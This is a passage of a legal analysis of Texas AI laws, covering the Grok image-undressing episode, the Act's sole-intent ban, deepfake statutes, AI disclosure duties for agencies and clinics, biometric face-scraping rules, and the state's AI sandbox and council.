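Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the edited images in public replies, often showing women, and in some cases children, in bikinis or transparent underwear. xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers and said in mid-January that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

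California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on January 14 and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. A bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general also wrote to the company that month to demand better safeguards. Texas had taken no action over Grok by the time Paxton sued OpenAI in October.

The Act had only just taken effect, and it would have been a poor basis for a case. Section 552.057(1) applies only if a company develops or distributes a system with the sole intent of producing illegal material, but Grok also answers questions, writes code and makes ordinary pictures. xAI did offer a "spicy" mode for sexual content. That suggests an intent to produce sexual images, but most sexual images are legal.

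The state's best argument would be that Grok's image editor is a separate AI system with its own purpose. The Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to allow this, but the editor could also change a background or restore an old photograph. A true general-purpose image model seems unlikely to meet a sole-intent test. An app could meet it if the general purpose were a sham, as with a supposed photo editor that only removed clothes.

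A purpose-built "nudify" app fits the ban much better, though its owner would still have defences. The owner might say that the only intent was to make money, but a court would probably distinguish the owner's motive from the system's purpose, because otherwise the ban would cover almost no business. A more serious defence is that the app was meant for pictures of consenting adults, though advertisements inviting customers to undress their classmates would defeat it. The section covers people who "develop or distribute" a system and doesn't mention those who deploy one, so the operator of a website running somebody else's model might argue that it did neither.

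### Other Texas laws on deepfakes

Other Texas laws are more useful against sexual deepfakes. *S.B. No. 441*, in force since September 1, 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly produce or distribute a realistic sexual deepfake without the depicted person's written consent. The offence is usually a misdemeanour, but it is a felony if the person is under 18. The image must show intimate parts or sexual conduct, so many of Grok's bikini pictures would fall outside this crime. They would also fall outside the Act's ban, which refers to the same crime.

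Oddly, the criminal law requires only knowledge, while the Act, which imposes civil penalties, requires sole intent. It is unsettled whether a company "knowingly produces" an image that its model makes for a user. SB 441 at least encourages developers to be careful by offering them a defence if they prohibit such images in their terms and take technical steps to prevent them, such as filtering outputs.

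SB 441 also lets victims sue for damages, which the Act doesn't. The owner of a public nudify app is liable if they know, or recklessly disregard, that the person depicted didn't consent. A website or app owner who recklessly facilitates such images "in exchange for payment" is also liable, so xAI may have increased its own exposure when it restricted image generation to subscribers. Websites must remove an image within 72 hours of the victim's request, and failing to do so is a deceptive trade practice.

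Chambers' *Big Tech, Big Law* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley Austin, describes two more Texas laws from 2025 that apply regardless of why a company built its model. HB 3133 requires social media platforms to take complaints about sexual deepfakes and remove the deepfakes within 48 hours. HB 581 requires age checks on websites with tools that can create sexual material harmful to minors.

### Is the intent standard a good idea?

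Colorado's attorney general offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations" of the state's new law. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that such a policy isn't binding and "gives businesses nothing concrete to plan against." Texas has put a similar focus on intent into its statute, where a new attorney general can't drop it. NetChoice's complaint that the bill left "intent" unclear still applies, and it matters for companies that know about a harm and carry on, but most employers can be confident that they didn't set out to discriminate.

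The intent standard is also cheap to comply with, because the Act's discrimination ban requires no notices, audits or records. Crenshaw complained that Colorado had not estimated what its rules would cost businesses. National employers save less from the Texas approach because they still have to meet rules elsewhere, such as New York City's requirement for a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools.

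Capriglione argued that Texas should aim at people who misuse AI. As Chambers puts it, the bans cover "intentional-use cases and affirmative design choices," so a bad result from a general tool isn't enough to violate them. Developers therefore aren't liable for everything their users do. The Grok episode is a strong counterexample to Capriglione's argument, though, because the harm came from a general tool and the company could restrict it within weeks.

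The main argument against the Act's intent standard is that intent is hard to prove. Mobley had over 100 rejections and a plausible account of biased training data, and Lin still dismissed his intent claims. A defender of the Act could reply that Mobley had to make his allegations before he could see Workday's documents, while the attorney general can demand documents before suing. That is an advantage, but it doesn't help if the documents show only that nobody checked the software for bias. Software can learn from past hiring decisions to reject older people without anyone intending it.

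Critics also worry that companies won't look for harm unless the law makes them. Government Technology reported that when Colorado postponed its original law in 2025, a coalition of public interest groups said the delay would leave residents unprotected from the risks of automated decisions. The Texas Act does not require private companies to test their hiring software for bias. It may even discourage testing slightly, since a company that finds a disparity and ignores it has created evidence against itself. The Act reduces that risk by providing a defence for violations found through testing.

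Workday says it rigorously tests its products anyway, and the threat of disparate impact suits gives other companies a reason to do the same. But people can bring those suits only if they suspect that software screened them out. Colorado will require employers to tell them, but the Act doesn't, so a rejected applicant in Texas may have to guess from the timing of a rejection email, as Mobley did.

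## Clinics, state agencies and scraped faces

Government agencies and health care providers, unlike employers, must tell people about some uses of AI. This duty, in section 552.051 of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, doesn't depend on intent. The provisions on faces and fingerprints don't require a harmful purpose either.

### A state agency's chatbot

The Texas Regulatory Efficiency Office runs a chatbot called SAM that answers questions about state permits, licences and regulations. Under section 552.051, the office must tell each consumer, before or at the time of the interaction, that SAM is an AI system, even if that would be obvious to any reasonable person. The notice must be clear, conspicuous and in plain language, and it can't use a "dark pattern," meaning a design that undermines users' ability to choose freely. The office may link to the notice on a separate web page, though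 many users won't open it.

The Act requires the office to give this notice only to SAM users who are consumers, a term that excludes people acting for a business. The duty therefore covers a person asking about a fishing licence but not a restaurant owner asking about a food permit, though in practice both would see the same page.

The Act also doesn't make clear which public bodies the duty covers. Section 552.051 refers to a "governmental agency," but the Act instead defines "governmental entity," which excludes public universities and hospital districts. A state university could therefore argue that the duty doesn't apply to its admissions chatbot.

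The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, a separate 2025 law on government use of AI, fills some of these gaps. It requires state agencies and local governments to post a standardised notice about any AI system that is public-facing or is a controlling factor in a decision about access to a government service. If an agency uses AI to sort benefit applications and applicants never interact with the system, section 552.051 doesn't require the agency to tell them about it, but SB 1964 requires a notice. SB 1964 also has its own rule on disclosing interactions with AI, but it waives that rule where the AI is obvious, and an agency that relied on this waiver could violate HB 149.

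The Department of Information Resources (DIR) published a template for the notice, called AI System Facts, on April 23, 2026. DIR's executive director, Tony Sauerhoff, told its board that the notice satisfies both laws, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*.

The Texas Regulatory Efficiency Office's *AI Standardized Notice* is a completed version of the template for SAM. It names the developer, Vulcan AI, and states that the office doesn't train any model on users' questions and that staff review a sample of conversations. One question on the template is whether the agency tested the system for accuracy, consistency and fairness. The office answered yes, but it describes only tests of accuracy, citations and refusals, and it gives no results. Agencies don't have to send DIR their completed notices, according to GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial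 Intelligence Governance Work*, so DIR may never notice such omissions.

### A clinic that uses AI to read scans

Section 552.051(f) applies if anyone uses an AI system "in relation to health care service or treatment," such as when a radiology clinic uses AI to flag possible tumours on chest scans. The provider must give the notice to the patient or the patient's personal representative no later than the day it first provides the service. In an emergency, the provider can wait until giving notice is reasonably possible, so a hospital could use AI to find a clot in an unconscious stroke patient's brain and tell the family afterwards.

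The health care disclosure duty in subsection (f) applies to "the provider of the service or treatment," whether public or private. *Privacy Legislation in Texas* (Huffman, Treas and Fleischaker, 2026) doesn't mention this duty and describes disclosure as an extra requirement for government entities. The Act defines health care services as those that a licensed, registered or certified individual provides, so a symptom-checking app with no clinician involved is probably not covered.

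Because of a drafting problem, the disclosure that clinics must give patients doesn't fit some uses of AI. Subsection (f) requires "the disclosure under Subsection (b)," in which an agency tells a consumer that he or she "is interacting with" an AI system. That describes a patient who types symptoms into a clinic's chatbot, but not a patient whose scan goes through software in another room.

The clinic could argue that it owes no notice, since the required statement would be false. The attorney general could answer that "in relation to" is very broad. The attorney general could also argue that the legislature had little reason to write a separate health care rule, with a deadline tied to the treatment, if it meant to cover only chatbots. The attorney general's reading seems better, but it would also cover software that transcribes a doctor's notes and perhaps software that schedules appointments.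 A cautious clinic would write on its intake form that it uses AI to help read scans.

The disclosure deadline is also unclear for existing patients. If a patient has come in for yearly scans since 2020 and the clinic starts using AI in 2027, the clinic "first provided" the service years before it used AI. A court would probably count from the first scan that involved AI.

These ambiguities matter less because the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, a law on electronic health records, fits the scan reader much better. Since September 1, 2025, it has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they stay within the scope of their licence, no other law forbids the particular use, and they review all records created with AI in line with Texas Medical Board standards. They must also tell patients that they use it, even if the patients don't interact with it.

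| | The Act, section 552.051 | SB 1188 | SB 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Government agencies and health care providers | Health care practitioners | State agencies and local governments |
| Which AI | Systems meant to interact with consumers, and AI used in relation to health care | AI used for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations | Public-facing systems, and those that control decisions on access to government services |
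| When | By the time of interaction or, for care, the day of first service | Not specified | Notice stays posted on related websites and applications |
| Form | Clear, conspicuous, plain language | Not specified | DIR's template |

A doctor who mentions AI deep in a long consent form might comply with SB 1188 but still violate the Act, which requires a conspicuous notice. SB 1964 lets public hospitals meet its own notice requirement with a general statement in consent forms that treatment may involve AI. This doesn't determine what notice the Act requires from those hospitals.

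SB 1188 is also easier to enforce than the Act. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one, without first giving the clinic 60 days to fix the problem. Regulators must investigate any credible allegation and can suspend a licence after three violations. The duty to review the AI's records probably protects patients more than either notice does, because a patient who knows the software was used still can't tell whether it read the scan correctly.

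None of these laws requires a bank or an airline to disclose that its customer service agent is a chatbot. Representative Suleman Lalani has filed a bill for the 2027 session, HB 914, that would extend the Act's disclosure duty to businesses and other private entities from September 1, 2027, according to 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI*. It would cover more systems than HB 1709, which required disclosure only for high-risk ones. It would also give the attorney general a rule for private companies that doesn't depend on intent. If the bill keeps the Act's rule on obvious cases, companies would have to label even a robotic voice that nobody could mistake for a person, though the label would cost them very little.

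### A company that scrapes faces

Suppose a company downloads photographs from public websites, measures the faces in them, and trains an AI model on the measurements. It later sells an app that names strangers from a snapshot. The main law here is section 503.001, an older biometric identifier law that HB 149 amended. It requires a company to inform people and get their consent before it captures their biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose. A record of face geometry is a biometric identifier, so the law covers the company's measurements even if it doesn't cover the photographs.

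Under a new subsection, (b-1), the company can't claim that people consented just because their pictures are online, unless the person in the picture made it publicly available. If a woman's friend posts a photo of her, that doesn't establish her consent. If she posts a selfie, the subsection doesn't help her, but it doesn't define posting as consent either, so the state could still argue that the company never informed her. A group photo is harder for the company to defend, because only one of the people in it may have posted it.

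Consent probably doesn't matter at the training stage. HB 149 exempts the training, processing and storage of biometric identifiers involved in developing or offering AI, unless someone uses or deploys a system to uniquely identify a specific individual. If the company had only trained an image generator, it would have no obligations under this law to the people in the photographs, no matter who posted them.

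The state could object that the exemption doesn't list capture, the step that requires consent, so the company needed permission to measure the faces even though it could then train on them freely. A court would probably side with the company, because the state's reading would make the exemption nearly useless for scraped photographs. That reading also fits badly with another new subsection, (f), which deals with identifiers "captured for the purpose of training" as if companies may capture them.

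The exemption ends when the company launches its app, because the system then identifies specific people, and the company doesn't have the consent it would need. It is unclear whether the company also becomes liable for the original scraping. The exemption has no time limit, so the state could argue that a system used for identification was never exempt. The company would point to subsection (f), which covers anyone who captures an identifier for training and later uses it for a non-exempt commercial purpose. That subsection applies the law's penalties and its rules on possession and destruction, but doesn't mention consent.

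Those rules restrict selling or sharing identifiers, and generally require companies to destroy them within a year after the purpose for collecting them ends. A company that deleted its measurements after training would have a better defence. But an app that identifies people by their faces needs a stored set of faces for comparison, so this company probably couldn't delete its measurements.

Its best defence may be another exemption that HB 149 added, for AI systems that prevent, detect or investigate fraud, harassment, security incidents "or any other illegal activity." This one has no exception for identification. A company could rely on it if it sold the app only to shops looking for known shoplifters, but not if it sold the app to people curious about strangers on a train. Many face identification products could serve both groups, and the law doesn't specify how to treat them.

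**Penalties.** Section 503.001 sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The law has no 60-day cure period, and Texas has collected far more money over biometric data than it has under the Act. Bracewell and Syed, whose firm represented Google, describe two settlements:

- Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion in July 2024 over its biometric data practices and related statements that Texas called deceptive.
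- Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion in May 2025 over biometric data, location tracking and private browsing.

Meta's settlement equals the maximum penalty for 56,000 violations at $25,000 each. Facebook has millions of users in Texas, and the state's claims also covered people who didn't use it, so the maximum possible penalty was probably far higher. Because both companies settled, neither case established how to count violations. The new training exemption probably wouldn't have protected Meta, since the Texas case centred on a Facebook feature that suggested names for people in photographs.

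### Face recognition by governments

Section 552.054 sets a separate, weaker limit for governmental entities. They may not, without a person's consent, develop or deploy an AI system to uniquely identify that person by using biometric data or by gathering images from the internet or other public sources. The ban applies only "if the gathering would infringe on any right" under the U.S. or Texas constitution or other law, so a police department that scraped photographs would violate the section only if the scraping was already unlawful.

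The definition of biometric data narrows the section further by excluding photographs, video and audio recordings, and any data generated from them. Most face recognition relies on data generated from photographs or video, so it falls outside the definition. Police who matched a suspect's picture against driver's licence photos wouldn't be using "biometric data" or gathering images from a public source. The definition also seems inconsistent, because it includes voiceprints, which software normally makes from audio recordings. The section still clearly covers identification from live scans of fingerprints or eyes.

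The biometric identifier law has no such exclusion, so the Act leaves a company less free than a police department to analyse a face in a photograph.

Subsection (c) may extend section 552.054 to companies as well, because it provides that "a violation of Section 503.001 is a violation of this section." Under a literal reading, the company with the face identification app would violate both laws and could owe the Act's penalties on top of the $25,000. So could a gym that took its members' fingerprints without consent, even if it used no AI.

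A company would reply that subsection (c) must restrain only governments, because the rest of section 552.054 does. However, section 503.001 governs capture for a commercial purpose, which governments seldom have, so limiting subsection (c) to them would leave it with almost no effect. The literal reading therefore has some force, but the attorney general has little need to test it, because the office can enforce section 503.001 without the notice and opportunity to cure that the Act requires.

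### The sandbox and the council

The Act also created a regulatory sandbox, in which DIR can let companies test AI systems while the state waives some of its rules. Suppose a start-up's AI handles insurance claims, which normally requires an adjuster's licence in Texas. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025) would require the start-up to get approval from both DIR and the Department of Insurance. In its application, the start-up would have to describe the system and its intended use, assess the effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, set out a plan for dealing with harm, and prove compliance with any applicable federal AI laws.

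If approved, the start-up could operate for up to 36 months, or longer if DIR found good cause. It would report quarterly on the system's performance, its risks, and user feedback. During the test, neither the attorney general nor a state agency could punish it for breaking a waived rule. The program's "legal protection" is mostly against state action, though, because nothing in the chapter stops a customer from suing over a mishandled claim.

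DIR can't waive the Act's own bans and disclosure duties. This is a small burden on participants, because a well-meaning company can easily obey the bans. It also means the sandbox is useful mainly to companies in licensed fields such as medicine, insurance and finance, since an ordinary software company faces few other state rules that DIR could waive.

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Artificial Intelligence Council* chapter creates a seven-member council to advise on the sandbox and on AI policy generally. The governor appoints three members and picks the chair, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House appoint two members each. The council must "ensure" that AI systems in Texas are ethical and developed in the public's best interest, but it can't adopt binding rules or guidance, or override a state agency. It can publish reports, train public employees and recommend new laws.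 It must also look for undue influence by technology companies, although the membership qualifications don't exclude people who work for them.

The council appears to have no members yet. Sauerhoff told DIR's board in the summer of 2026 that appointments were still pending, and there has been no sign of any since. The Act sets no deadline for them. There is also no public sign that a company has entered the sandbox. The two delays may be connected, because the Act requires DIR to consult the council in creating the sandbox.

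SB 1964 created a similar advisory board and sandbox, which are further along than the Act's and which people sometimes confuse with them. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board* (2025) announced the appointment of six agency officials and two technology executives to the board, which helps state agencies use AI. Strategic Partnerships, a consulting firm, wrongly described that board as part of the Act. Public bodies use the SB 1964 sandbox to try out vendors' AI systems, and DIR has begun working with six state agencies there.

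A lack of money could also explain the slow start, because HB 149 excuses state agencies from unfunded duties. An agency that claims this exemption must certify it in its next budget request and estimate the cost of complying. No agency is publicly known to have done so. The exemption also wouldn't obviously explain the empty council, since elected officials make the appointments and doing so costs very little.

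Some of the cheaper work has gone ahead despite the clause. DIR published its notice, and every state agency completed a 2026 technology review that included questions about its use of AI, as both HB 149 and SB 1964 require. An agency without funding might be able to skip the Act's chatbot disclosure, but SB 1964 has no similar clause, so the agency would still have to give the notice required under that law. Cities, counties and private clinics can't rely on the clause because it covers only state agencies.
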